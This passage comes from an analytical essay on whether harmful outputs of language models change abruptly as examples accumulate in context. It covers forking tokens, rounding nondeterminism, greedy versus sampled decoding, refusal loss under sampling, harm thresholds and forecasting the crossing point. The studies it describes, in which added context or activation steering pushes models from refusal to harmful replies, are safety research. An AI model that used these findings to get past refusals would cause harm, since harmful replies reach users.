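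With only 30 samples for each alternative, some of these apparent changes could have been noise. In *Forking Fast*, Bigelow, Zur and colleagues (2026) repeated the analysis on 100 multiple-choice questions with 200 samples for each alternative, and on two questions with 1,000. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct and a DeepSeek reasoning model of the same size. As the number of samples grew, most of the jaggedness disappeared, at almost exactly the rate expected from pure sampling noise. The chances of each final answer still stayed flat or drifted slowly over long stretches, separated by sharp changes that sometimes came after just one token.

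The researchers used this pattern to reduce the computation needed for the analysis. Their method locates the sharp changes, then averages neighbouring positions within each stable stretch. When they measured at every fourth token, smoothed estimates from five samples per alternative were as accurate as raw estimates from 25. Measuring at every sixteenth token instead more than doubled the error near forking tokens, because forks fell between the measured positions. Smoothing also did not improve estimates at the largest forks. The study covers two small models and short answers, so it provides little evidence about how often forks occur in larger models or long conversations.

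The probability of a final answer can be stable before a forking token and then change sharply at that token. Under ordinary sampling, the chance of a final answer before a token is sampled is the average of its chances after each possible token, weighted by how likely each token is. Suppose two tokens are equally likely, and one leads to a harmful answer 98% of the time and the other 2% of the time. The chance of a harmful answer is 50% before the token is sampled and either 98% or 2% afterwards. Someone who estimated 50% beforehand would have been right, but could not have known whether this conversation would end in a harmful answer.

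The two forking studies kept the prompt fixed and tracked the probabilities as the reply grew, so they don't show that the chance of a harmful reply jumps when someone adds one more example to the prompt. But the reply stays in the context for later turns, so a fork can influence the rest of the conversation.

Many answers have no fork. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, stopped small Qwen3 models after each sentence of their reasoning and made them answer immediately. For the version with 4 billion parameters, the answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. It almost never changed when the task was to choose a tool. On multiple-choice and numerical questions, however, the reasoning contained about three brief reversals on average, where the answer changed and then changed back after at most three sentences. Near-ties could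 explain these reversals, because the researchers recorded only the most probable answer on these tasks, and small movements around L = 0 would be enough to switch it.

### Rounding errors at near-ties

Greedy decoding often gives different outputs for the same context, though in theory it should always give the same one. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines in September 2025, reports a test in which the company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, 1,000 times at temperature zero. The 1,000 responses included 80 different texts, but all were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first differed when giving Feynman's place of birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City".

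The cause is rounding. Computers store numbers with limited digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10^20 and then subtracting 10^20 gives 0, because the rounding removes the 0.1, but subtracting 10^20 from itself first and then adding 0.1 gives 0.1. A server handles many users' requests in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions, so a user's answer can depend on how busy the service is.

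These errors are tiny, so they change the output only when two tokens are almost tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example. In one run, the model's next word had a 49.75% probability of being "know" and a 43.91% probability of being "have". In another run with the same prompt and weights, the probabilities were 46.64% and 46.65%, so the model wrote "have" instead of "know".

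Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, tested whether the margin or the size of the error matters more. They ran the same models in two common 16-bit number formats, BF16 and FP16, which round differently. Under greedy decoding, between 49% and 100% of prompts produced different text in the two formats, depending on the model and the task. In one small model, the median margin at the first differing token was about 0.00001, and about half of these cases were exact ties. In comparable cases where the formats agreed, the median margin was about 5.9. The errors accumulated in the model's earlier layers were about the same size in both groups, so they could not explain why the formats agreed in one group and not the other.

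*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) measured the noise from batching in a very small Qwen model. With FP16, running each text in a batch of 32 instead of alone changed the top token at 62 of 32,640 positions. At all 62, the top two logits had been less than 0.05 apart, a gap that small occurring at only 4.3% of positions overall. With BF16, which keeps fewer digits, 320 top tokens changed, and with FP32, which keeps more, none did.

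The typical BF16 noise in the gap was 0.084, about three times the 0.027 that the 89th example adds to L. If the running example had noise of this size, a typical error could reverse the greedy output with anywhere from about 85 to 91 examples in the context. With 88, the model might give its usual answer on a quiet server and the persona's answer on a busy one. This is not a flip as defined here, because the context is the same, but it means the context and the weights don't fully determine which example sets off the flip.

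Rounding also limits how smooth the log-odds can be. Felicio notes that BF16 logits can only take values 0.0625 to 0.25 apart, and finds exact ties between the top two tokens at a median of 1.16% of greedy steps. In the running example, adding one example near the crossing point moves L by less than half the smallest spacing, so after rounding, the measured log-odds would often stay the same for an example or two and then move by a whole step.

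Most of the differences that noise causes are harmless. On a set of programming problems, Du and colleagues found that only 26% of one model's programs were identical in the two formats, but 98% gave the same result when run. On maths problems, however, 19% of the same model's answers changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right. These changes nearly cancelled out, so overall accuracy was 27% in one format and 28% in the other. Long chains of reasoning make the problem worse because an early difference has more steps in which to grow. When Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, its accuracy on competition maths had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points. For models without long reasoning, the figure was below 2 points.

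Small changes in wording seem to matter more than rounding. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) found that, at temperature zero, about 24% of GPT-4o mini's outputs were distinct when the input was identical, and 57% when the researchers altered it slightly.

Operators can remove most of this noise if they accept slower or more expensive service. When Thinking Machines fixed the order of the additions, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical. In a separate speed test, the company's improved version took 42 seconds for a job that normally took 26. Du and colleagues found a faster partial remedy, which repeats the last calculation in FP32 only when the top two tokens are nearly tied. It raised exact agreement between formats from 41% to 63% on maths problems and added less than 4% to the running time. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty instead trained a model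 to have wider margins, which cut the number of changed tokens by 35% but lowered accuracy by 1.3 to 2.9 points. Removing the noise completely would make the running example switch at the 89th example every time, but the switch would be just as abrupt.

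## Whether a change of output is a real discontinuity in harm

A sudden change of output matters for safety only if the harm changes suddenly too. The argument that it can has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A deployed model affects the world through what it emits.
2. What it emits is discrete, since a reply is either one sequence of tokens or another.
3. Some harms depend on which output occurs.
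4. Therefore, consequences can jump while log-probabilities creep.

The premises are true of many systems, though each has exceptions. A bigger problem appears when the operator samples the model's replies instead of using greedy decoding.

### Exceptions to the premises

Some systems pass on probabilities instead of text. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AI, includes a classifier that detects misuse by outputting the probability of harm. If its score rises from 49.9% to 50.6%, the next program receives only a slightly larger number. Usually, though, something has to turn the score into an action, such as blocking a message or letting it through, and the sudden change reappears at that step. But the operator can choose the score at which it happens, and could block messages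 at 1%, whereas greedy decoding between two possible answers always switches at 50%.

Discrete outputs can also have similar consequences. A model that sets a thermostat in whole degrees can go from 20 to 21 with little effect on anyone. Text often has intermediate cases too. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models and used another model to sort the replies into refusals, partial answers (limited information with warnings) and full compliance. Llama-3.1-8B refused in 83.1% of its replies, answered partially in 10.9% and complied fully in 5.9%. A model that moved from refusal to partial answers and then to full compliance would become harmful in stages. Scholten, Günnemann and Schwinn (2024), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models*, allow for such cases by scoring each reply from 0 to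 1 according to how much forbidden information it reveals.

Other harms are effectively all or nothing. A command either deletes a database or leaves it alone, and a reply either contains someone's password or doesn't. Scholten and colleagues point out that leaking this sort of information in a small fraction of replies can be as bad as leaking it in most of them. The third premise requires only that some harms are all or nothing.

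Invented legal citations are a well-documented example. In the American case *Mata v. Avianca*, lawyers filed a brief that cited six court decisions made up by ChatGPT, and the judge imposed sanctions. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026) presents a very simple model of how a chatbot could go from sound legal argument to fabrication. The model represents each kind of content, such as case facts, valid argument and invented cases, as a short list of numbers. At each step, it emits the kind of content that best matches a weighted average of the text so far. The average drifts as the text grows, and after six pieces of valid argument, the best match becomes an invented case.

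This is a simple example of the argument above, with a gradual drift and a sudden bad output. The researchers chose the numbers themselves, assumed greedy decoding, and reduced the language model to a single component. Their calculation shows that a switch like this is possible, but it is very weak evidence about what ChatGPT did in the *Mata* case.

The harm in this case also depended on what happened after the output. The invented decisions did no damage while they were in a draft, and a lawyer who looked them up could have deleted them. According to Restrepo and colleagues, the sanctions were mainly for continuing to vouch for the decisions after the court had questioned them. If someone can easily undo an act, the output still switches at a single example, but the only damage is the effort of correcting it. The argument is strongest for AI agents that run commands without review and can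 take irreversible actions.

### Expected and realised harm

The strongest objection concerns sampling, which is probably how the leading commercial models choose their words. For a model that samples, we can calculate an average over its possible replies:

expected harm = sum over all replies of (probability of the reply × damage it does)

If only one reply is harmful, expected harm is p × D, where p is the probability of that reply and D is the damage it does. As long as D stays the same, a gradual rise in p causes a gradual rise in expected harm, with no jump at 50%.

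The same is true with many possible replies. The change in expected harm can't be larger than the total variation (the amount of probability that moves between replies) times the difference in damage between the worst reply and the best. In the running example, the 89th example moves about 0.7 percentage points of probability. If the persona's answer does $1 million of damage and the usual answer does none, the 89th example adds about $7,000 to an expected harm that was already about $499,000.

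Greedy decoding escapes this objection, because expected harm then jumps from zero to $1 million at the 89th example.

Each person gets one reply, so the harm they experience is either nothing or the full D, never the expected harm. Defenders of the original argument can raise this as an objection, but it does not make the crossing point a discontinuity. Under sampling, the harmless and harmful replies are both possible in the same context, and the difference in harm between them is D whether the context contains no examples or 89. Extra context only changes how often people get the harmful reply.

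Whether expected or realised harm is the better guide depends on the situation. A company that refunds customers for wrong answers and has a million conversations a month will pay close to the expected amount. A person in crisis can't rely on averages, because they might have only one conversation. Nor can a company whose agent could destroy the only copy of its records, because it might not survive the first failure. Smooth expected harm is little comfort in these last two cases. But they require a very low probability of harm, and a probability just below 50% is far too high.

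### A thousand identical conversations

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 conversations that all have exactly the same context, and that each persona answer in the running example counts as a harmful reply. The number of harmful replies then depends on the decoding rule:

| Examples in context | Harmful replies with greedy decoding | Average number with sampling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 0 | 24 |
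| 28 | 0 | 99 |
| 88 | 0 | 499 |
| 89 | 1,000 | 506 |
| 192 | 1,000 | 899 |
| 256 | 1,000 | 960 |

Between 88 and 89 examples, the sampled total rises by about seven, while chance typically moves it by about 16 in either direction. An operator who ran one batch with 88 examples and another with 89 could not reliably tell from the totals which was which.

With no examples, greedy decoding never gives a harmful reply. Each sampled reply has a 0.247% chance of being harmful, so the chance of at least one harmful reply in 1,000 conversations is 1 − (1 − 0.00247)^1000, or 92%. Sampling therefore removes the jump, but harmful replies start to appear with fewer examples. After the crossing point, sampling is safer, because with 192 examples it still gives the usual answer in about 100 of the 1,000 conversations and greedy decoding never does.

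Harm also comes early within a single conversation. Suppose the model answers one question before the first example and another after each new example, and that its answers aren't added to the context. If its answers are sampled, the chance that it has given at least one harmful answer passes 50% at 21 examples, about a quarter of the way to the crossing point.

The total jumps from 0 to 1,000 only if the conversations are identical. If people ask different questions, each conversation has its own crossing point, and the total will rise more gradually even with greedy decoding. But companies often put the same instructions and examples before every customer's question. A small edit to this shared text could push many conversations past their crossing points on the same day, which would be harder to deal with than the same number of failures spread over a year.

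### Greedy and sampled replies in real models

Real models can also look safer under greedy decoding than they are under sampling. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) describes a prompt whose greedy reply was safe, according to human reviewers, although several sampled replies were harmful. For some prompts, it puts the share of harmful replies at perhaps 1% to 10%. At 5%, ten sampled replies would have a 40% chance of including at least one harmful one, while a greedy test would detect no risk. Scholten and colleagues studied models trained to forget certain information. Greedy tests suggested that the training had worked, but sampling recovered most of the information.

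The best recent measurements come from *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (Howard, Su and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven open models with up to 27 billion parameters on 2,650 prompts. The study first recorded which prompts each model refused under greedy decoding, then sampled ten replies to each prompt at a temperature of 2. On average, 91.9% of the sampled replies to the refused prompts were still refusals, but for between 14.5% and 38.2% of those prompts, at least one of the ten replies was coherent and did not refuse.

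If the lost refusals were spread evenly over the prompts, ten samples would have included at least one for about 57% of the prompts. The actual figures were lower, which suggests that the failures are concentrated in certain prompts, though part of the difference arises because incoherent replies count as lost refusals but not as coherent answers. These results also exaggerate the danger in ordinary use, because most products use a temperature below 2 and some of the prompts were harmless questions that the models should have answered.

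In Larsen's tests, sampling made replies less consistent without making them more harmful on average. He used four temperatures from 0 to 1, with five replies at each. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received at least two different labels among refusal, partial answer and compliance. At temperature 0 alone, 5% to 12% did, because of rounding errors and inconsistent labelling, compared with 13% to 24% at temperature 1. But the overall rate of full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suggests that less coherent replies may be responsible. Sampling also adds refusals where the greedy reply would have complied, which offsets some of the harm it adds elsewhere. The unstable requests were often ones where the right answer is debatable. For Llama-3.1-8B, about 89% of the copyright requests were unstable, compared with none of the 15 about self-harm.

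Howard and colleagues propose generating the first few tokens greedily and checking whether they look like the start of a refusal. If they do, the system continues greedily and returns the refusal. Otherwise, it discards those tokens and samples a reply from the beginning. This raised the share of refusals preserved at temperature 2 from 91.9% to 98.3%. For prompts that the model did not refuse, it typically added only 2% to 4% to the response time.

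If the model's usual answer is a refusal, a perfect version of this rule would produce no harmful replies across the 1,000 conversations with 88 examples, because the greedy reply is still a refusal. With 89 examples, it would produce about 506. Ordinary sampling has no such jump. Yet for any number of examples, the rule would produce no more harmful replies than sampling or greedy decoding, and usually fewer than at least one of them. A smooth rise in harm is therefore not necessarily safer than a sudden one, because the smooth rise can include more harm from the start.

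In the same study, when a model's greedy reply was neither a refusal nor harmful, 0.7% to 1.4% of the sampled replies were harmful. Howard and colleagues consider this a low risk, but it would still mean about 7 to 14 harmful replies in 1,000 such conversations.

### The tolerance threshold

Whether 7 harmful replies in 1,000 is acceptable depends on the operator's tolerance threshold, which is the highest probability of a harmful output it will accept. Bigelow and colleagues put the transition point of their curves at around 50%, which is sensible for describing how a model learns from context but has little to do with how much risk is acceptable.

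A simple calculation gives a more suitable threshold. Suppose that ending a conversation or passing it to a human causes a loss of c, and that a harmful reply causes a loss of D. If the reply has probability p of being harmful, letting the model reply causes an average loss of p × D, so the operator should step in once p exceeds c/D. If a harmful reply is 1,000 times as bad as an interruption, the threshold is 0.1%. A threshold of 50% would make sense only if a harmful reply were twice as bad as an interruption.

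In the running example with sampling, a model is already over a 0.1% threshold before it reads any examples. It passes a 1% threshold at the third example and a 5% threshold at the 17th. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would delay the 1% crossing to the 27th example.

A change that looks small on the whole curve can be large relative to a strict threshold. The first example raises the probability of a harmful reply from 0.25% to 0.67%, which is less than half a percentage point but makes harm 2.7 times as likely. The 89th example raises the probability by only about 1.4% in relative terms. If an operator set a threshold of 0.5%, the first example alone would take the probability from half the limit to well over it, even though the curve is smooth.

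The threshold should also account for people who resend a request. Under sampling, each attempt is a new draw. If the harmful reply has a probability of 0.25%, it takes about 280 attempts to have an even chance of getting it, but at 10% it takes only seven. Under greedy decoding, a repeated request gets the same reply every time, unless rounding errors change it.

Checking that a model's probability of giving a harmful reply is below a strict threshold takes many samples. Scholten and colleagues provide an upper bound on this probability, based on the number of harmful replies in a sample. If none of n replies is harmful, the operator can be 95% confident that the true probability is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n. A thousand harmless replies therefore only show that it is below about 0.3%. A threshold of 0.1% requires about 3,000 harmless replies, and a threshold of one in a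 million requires about three million.

For harms that come in degrees, a sample of replies gives a bound on the chance that a reply's harm score exceeds any chosen level. This bound holds for all levels at once, so it is looser than a bound for a single level. With 1,000 replies and 95% confidence, it adds a margin of about 3.9 percentage points, even if no sampled reply exceeds the level. An operator who cares about only one level can fix it in advance and use the tighter bound. Either bound applies to one context, and a longer conversation is a new context that needs its own sample. This is one reason to want forecasts of rare behaviour.

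### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have had a similar disagreement about differences between models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, and argued that researchers can't predict such abilities by extrapolating from smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the apparent jumps mostly come from how researchers score the answers.

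Suppose a task has a five-digit answer, and larger models are steadily better at each digit. If the chance of getting a digit right rises from 50% to 70% to 90%, the average number of wrong digits falls from 2.5 to 1.5 to 0.5. But if errors in different digits are independent, the chance of getting all five right rises from 3% to 17% to 59%. A researcher who gives credit only for perfect answers would see almost no success and then a rapid rise.

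Schaeffer and colleagues tested this on OpenAI's GPT-3 family, using multiplication of two-digit numbers and addition of four-digit numbers. When they counted wrong digits instead of perfect answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. With enough test questions, they found that even the smallest models gave perfect answers more often than chance. They also found that more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests for language models, appeared under two scoring rules. One requires the output to match the correct answer exactly. The other gives full credit if the correct option has the highest probability and no credit otherwise, which is the same step function as greedy decoding.

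Despite this similarity, if a deployed model uses greedy decoding, its context-driven flips are real jumps rather than a mirage, because the decoding rule is part of the product. An operator who replaces greedy decoding with sampling changes what people receive, whereas a researcher who changes the scoring rule changes only how the model is measured.

All-or-nothing scores are sometimes appropriate, even in the original dispute. Jason Wei, the lead author of the 2022 paper, argued in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38. He accepted that 37 may be closer than −2.591, but thought giving it partial credit would be arbitrary. He agreed that a smooth measure would be very valuable if it could predict the all-or-nothing one, but had seen no substantial evidence that it could.

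In *Emergent abilities and grokking* (Windows on Theory, 2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak compares emergent abilities to an athlete learning to clear a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump height increases gradually with training, but the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Barak thinks some sharp transitions are real for this reason, especially in reasoning tasks where every step has to be right.

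Barak's point applies to harms that require a long chain of correct steps, such as a complicated cyberattack or the ten-token command described earlier. These stay rare for longer and then quickly become likely. Harms that require only one mistake become likely early. Across 1,000 conversations, the chance of at least one harmful reply passes 50% when the probability in each is only 0.07%. The same gradual change in a model can therefore produce a late, steep rise in one kind of harm and an early rise in another.

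Later work supports parts of both positions. In *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, Alpay and Alakkad (2026) proved that a jump in an all-or-nothing score does not imply a jump in the underlying confidence. They also found an example in a group of language models, where the all-or-nothing score stayed near zero until one model succeeded, while a graded score rose smoothly.

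On the other hand, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, found thresholds that don't disappear with a smoother score. They trained more than 30 models and tracked each one's average error at predicting text. On four of 12 tests, performance stayed at the level of guessing until this error fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. On two of the four, they also measured the probability of the correct answer and saw the same pattern. This is good evidence that scoring rules don't explain every case of emergence, but performance improved gradually after the threshold rather than jumping.

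Shah and colleagues consider such thresholds as part of Google DeepMind's case that general AI capabilities will improve fairly smoothly. They concede that people often care about the all-or-nothing measure, and that it isn't clear anyone can predict it from a smooth one. Even so, they consider the impact of crossing thresholds "likely to be minimal", because other technologies have thresholds too and sudden leaps in progress are rare. They can accept some surprises as long as these are not too large, too frequent or too general.

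DeepMind predicts smooth progress as developers add computing power, data and research effort. Such progress helps developers because they can test each new model and prepare for the next. But context can suddenly change a model's behaviour within one conversation, even after the model has passed its tests, so DeepMind's prediction is not evidence that these changes will do little harm.

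## Whether the crossing point can be forecast

Smooth change helps an operator only if someone can use it to predict roughly when a flip will come. Researchers debated this kind of forecast for larger models before they applied it to longer contexts, and most of their arguments apply there too.

### The debate over larger models

In 2022, the BIG-Bench researchers reported seven tasks on which performance rose sharply at a certain model size, while the log-probability of the right answer increased smoothly. Some AI safety researchers thought this smooth increase might offer early warning of a "sharp left turn", a hypothetical moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly outgrow the methods that keep it safe. If deception or power-seeking also became gradually more probable before it appeared in a model's text, developers could measure its log-probability in current models and anticipate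 the problem.

They soon narrowed the claim, saying that the direction of the trend could show whether a behaviour would eventually appear, but not exactly when. A forecast without a date would still be useful, because it could give developers a reason to be careful about training larger models and help safety researchers decide which problems to work on first.

Critics asked which point on each smooth line marks the jump, and the plots didn't show this. They also objected that the plots included tasks where performance had jumped but left out tasks where it had stayed flat. If log-probability rises just as smoothly on the flat tasks, a rise doesn't help predict which tasks will jump. This is a good objection, and it also applies to context, because a rise in the log-odds L can't be treated as a warning until we know how often L rises in conversations that never flip.

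Another reason for the critics' doubt was that a smooth average can hide abrupt changes inside a model. During training, models learn to copy repeated patterns fairly suddenly, and this barely shows in their overall error. The critics also had doubts because a flat trend can result from a poor test, such as one with an unsuitable prompt. On a BIG-Bench task called Web of Lies, models of every size scored about 50% with the standard prompt. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, scores rose with model size from about 45% to nearly 100%.

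Defenders of forecasting replied that predicting the date of the crossing requires more than the trend. A forecaster also needs to know what counts as success, how long the answer is, how many steps have to be right, and how much the logits vary between questions. They suggested a blind test in which someone sees only the results of smaller models and predicts those of larger ones. The two sides expected different results, but neither had run the test.

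Schaeffer and colleagues argued that emergent abilities mostly come from the choice of scoring rule, but an objection about timing has lasted. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, said in Quanta Magazine in 2024 that their paper doesn't explain how to predict when a measure will suddenly improve, or which measure will, so "in that sense, these abilities are still unpredictable".

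A blind test is much easier to run for context length than for model size. Anyone with access to a model's log-probabilities can measure them with a short context, write down a prediction, and then add more examples to check it, without training a new model.

### Why the rival behaviour matters

The log-probability of a harmful reply can rise without bringing a flip closer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that early in a conversation a harmful reply has a probability of 0.01% and a refusal has a probability of 1%, with the rest spread over irrelevant or garbled replies. Later, as the model better identifies the topic, the harmful reply rises to 0.1% and the refusal to 10%. Both log-probabilities have risen by 2.3, so the log-odds of the harmful reply against the refusal are still −4.6.

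Wei and colleagues reported a similar pattern in their 2022 paper on emergent abilities. On a set of multiple-choice questions, the log-probabilities of the right and wrong answers both rose slowly with training computation and separated only above about 10^22 operations. They attributed the rise in both to larger models giving fewer extremely low probabilities. Someone who tracked only the wrong answers would have seen them become more likely for a long time and might have expected them to end up more likely than the right ones.

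The quantity to forecast depends on the decoding rule. If the operator always takes the most probable reply, only the log-odds between the two behaviours matter. These are unchanged in the invented example, so the flip is no closer than before. If the operator samples, the probability of the harmful reply matters too, and it has risen tenfold. The Yes-or-No questions in the persona experiments avoid this complication because the two probabilities add up to almost one, so either determines the other. Most real conversations have more than two possible behaviours, so a forecaster has to track several at once.

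### Solving for the crossing point

Setting the log-odds to zero in the belief-dynamics formula, L = b + γN^(1−α), gives the crossing point:

N* = (−b/γ)^(1/(1−α))

Activation steering of strength m moves the crossing point by adding a × m to b. If a were 1 in the running example, steering with m = 1 would move the point from 88 examples to 56, and steering with m = −1 would move it to 130.

Bigelow and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the crossing points that the formula predicted at different steering strengths and those they observed. They suggest that predicting such transitions may be essential for controlling language models safely. The result is strong evidence that the formula captures how steering and examples combine, but much weaker evidence that anyone could forecast a flip.

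The reason is how they divided the data. They held out steering strengths rather than long contexts, so the data used for the fit already included flips at other strengths, often both above and below the one being predicted. An operator worried about a first flip has no earlier flips to fit. A real forecast would use only contexts in which the persona's answer was still rare, say below 5%, and would be made before anyone tried a longer context.

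Predictions can also correlate strongly with the true crossing points and still have large errors. If every prediction were twice the true crossing point, the correlation would be 1, but the warnings would come far too late.

Small errors in the fitted numbers can change the forecast a great deal. In the running example, b is −6, γ is 1 and the exponent 1 − α is 0.4, so N* is about 88. The table shows how the forecast changes if one of these estimates is wrong by 10% and the others are right.

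| Estimate that is wrong | Forecast if it is 10% too small | Forecast if it is 10% too large |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the starting log-odds b | 68 | 112 |
| Rate γ | 115 | 69 |
| Exponent 1 − α | 145 | 59 |

Discounting later examples makes the change gradual, but it also makes the crossing point, N*, harder to predict. The exponent of N is 0.4, so solving for N* means raising −b/γ to the power 2.5. A 1% error in b or γ therefore produces an error of about 2.5% in N*, and a 1% error in the exponent produces one of about 4.5%. If later examples were discounted more heavily and the exponent were 0.2, a 1% error in b would produce an error of about 5%.

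An operator who estimated b at −6.6 instead of −6 would expect the crossing at 112 examples. At that point, the true probability of the persona's answer would already be 65%.

### Forecasting from the early part of the curve

In practice the errors in the three numbers are related, because a forecaster estimates them together from the same measurements. This makes the individual errors harder to notice. The three curves below all follow the belief-dynamics formula. The middle one is the running example, and I chose the other two to match it exactly at 1 and 16 examples.

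| Exponent | L at 0 examples | L at 1 | L at 5 | L at 16 | L at 64 | Crossing point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −5.68 | −5.00 | −4.16 | −2.97 | −0.26 | 70 |
| 0.4 | −6.00 | −5.00 | −4.10 | −2.97 | −0.72 | 88 |
| 0.3 | −6.57 | −5.00 | −4.03 | −2.97 | −1.11 | 119 |

Between 1 and 16 examples, the outer curves stay within 0.07 of the middle one. That is less than the typical rounding noise of 0.084 that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in a single reading from a small model. Averaging over many questions would reduce the noise, and a reading with no examples would help to separate the curves. But someone with a modest set of measurements from the first 16 examples could reasonably predict the flip anywhere between 70 and 119 examples.

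A straight-line forecast is less accurate. In the running example, extending the trend between 8 and 16 examples puts the crossing at about 48, which is too early because later examples have less effect. Predicting the crossing too early is at least an error on the safe side.

Lower thresholds are much easier to forecast. All three curves reach a probability of 10% between 26 and 31 examples, because the forecaster has to extrapolate only a short way beyond the data. This helps operators, whose tolerance thresholds are usually far below 50%. An operator with a threshold of 10% could act on a forecast that would be almost useless for predicting N*. But the running example exceeds a threshold of 0.1% from the start, so an operator with that threshold may have nothing left to forecast.

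Arora and colleagues did run a true extrapolation test. Their Bayesian law predicted best from the first 5% of each curve, with an error of 4.9%, but it lost this advantage with more data. Averaged over the five models tested, a power law was slightly ahead with the first 10% of the curve (4.2% error against 4.4%), and the four laws were nearly equal with 20% or more.

The test also shows that a law can fit complete curves well and still forecast poorly. A version of the Bayesian law with more free parameters fitted complete curves slightly better than the simpler version, with an error of 2.7% compared with 2.8%. When it was fitted to only the first 5% of each curve, its error on the rest was 18.2%, nearly four times that of the simpler version. The bounded power law, which levels off at both ends, also fitted complete curves well, but its forecasts had an error of 11.4%.

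These errors of 5% are small, but they come from an easy setting. The models had at most 114 million parameters and learned from artificial sequences drawn equally from five sources, so each source had a starting probability of around 20%. A harmful behaviour that safety training has pushed down to 0.25% has to rise much further before it becomes dominant, and the early part of its curve contains less information about the end. Arora and colleagues later suppressed some of the sources by further training, but for those models they reported only how well the laws fitted complete curves.

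For real language models, too, they reported only fits to the whole curve, and some of those were poor. On the persona questions, the Bayesian law's error for Llama-3.1-8B was about 2% of the average probability. On harmful requests, where they measured the probability that the reply began with "Here is how", the error was 19% for the same model, 35% for the 405-billion-parameter version and 81% for a version with 3 billion. The other laws did about equally badly. This may be partly because the probabilities were low, which makes any error large by comparison. Even so, a formula that can't fit the whole curve closely is unlikely to forecast the second half from the first.

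Many of the models also performed worse near the end of their context windows, the most text they can read at once, so the researchers excluded the last 10% of each window. The laws therefore don't cover that region, which very long conversations may reach.

Arora and colleagues suggest that their approach could help predict safety failures in long conversations. That is plausible, but neither they nor Bigelow and colleagues report forecasting a flip in a real language model using only data from before it happened.

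### Formulas based on attention

Two physicists at George Washington University, Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, have tried to calculate the tipping point from a model's internal workings. Their method doesn't require observing the flip, so it would be a real forecast if it worked.

Attention is the mechanism that determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. *Jekyll-and-Hyde Tipping Point in an AI's Behavior* (Johnson and Huo, 2025) reduces a language model to a single attention head, the basic unit of this mechanism. Like the simple model of invented legal citations by Restrepo and colleagues, the head produces whichever kind of content best matches a weighted average of the text so far. To compare two vectors (lists of numbers), the head multiplies their matching entries and adds up the results. The sum, called the dot product, is larger when the vectors point in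 similar directions or are longer.

Suppose the prompt favours good content at first. Each good output joins the text and pulls the average towards the vector for good content. If the vector for bad content is long and points in a similar direction, the good vector can have a larger dot product with the bad vector than with itself. In that case, each good output reduces the lead of good content over bad until the lead is gone.

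Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, give this formula for the number of good outputs before the first bad one:

n* = [sum over prompt items of (P·G − P·H) × e^(P·G/T)] / [(G·H − G·G) × e^(G·G/T)]

P is the vector for an item in the prompt, G is the vector for good content, H is the vector for harmful content, and T is a constant set by the design of the attention head. The result is rounded up to a whole number.

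For example, suppose the prompt is the single vector P = (1, −0.95), G is (1, 0) and H is (1.1, 1). P·G is 1 and P·H is 0.15, so good content starts with a lead of 0.85. G·H is 1.1 and G·G is 1, so each good output reduces the lead by 0.1. The exponentials on the top and bottom of the formula are equal here and cancel out, leaving 0.85/0.1 = 8.5. The head therefore produces nine good outputs and then a bad one. Once bad content appears, it reinforces itself and the head doesn't return to good content.

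The 2025 formula is exact for one simplified head. It leaves out the order of the tokens, all the other layers, and the matrices that a real head learns in training. In the paper's main example, the formula gives a tipping point after 10 outputs, which matched a numerical simulation of the same head. This confirms the algebra, but not whether real models tip for the same reason.

The February 2026 paper tested six real but very small models, with between 124 million and 410 million parameters. One of them was GPT-2, from 2019. To obtain G and H, the researchers averaged the activations in the second-to-last layer for six good phrases and six bad ones. Each model then continued a set of prompts for 300 tokens with greedy decoding. Excluding the control prompts, this gave 18 combinations of model and prompt.

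By the paper's count, the formula was right in 16 of 18 cases. A rule that always predicts bad content straight away would be right in 13. Those 13 cases had no later flip to forecast, so any evidence that the formula can predict timing comes from the other five. Both mistakes involved negation. The activations for "The Earth is not flat" resemble those for the claim that it is flat, although the sentence is true. Bad content also included off-topic or degenerate text, which is common in models of this age and is a different problem from a safety-trained model turning harmful.

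*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, July 2026) extends the theory to models with many layers and tests it on seven models, the largest with 12 billion parameters. Without fitting anything to the individual models, Huo and Johnson correctly predicted whether tipping would be immediate or delayed in 19 of 21 cases. Each prediction chose between those two outcomes and did not give the number of examples before tipping. If immediate tipping was as common as in the earlier test, always guessing "immediate" would have been right about 15 times.

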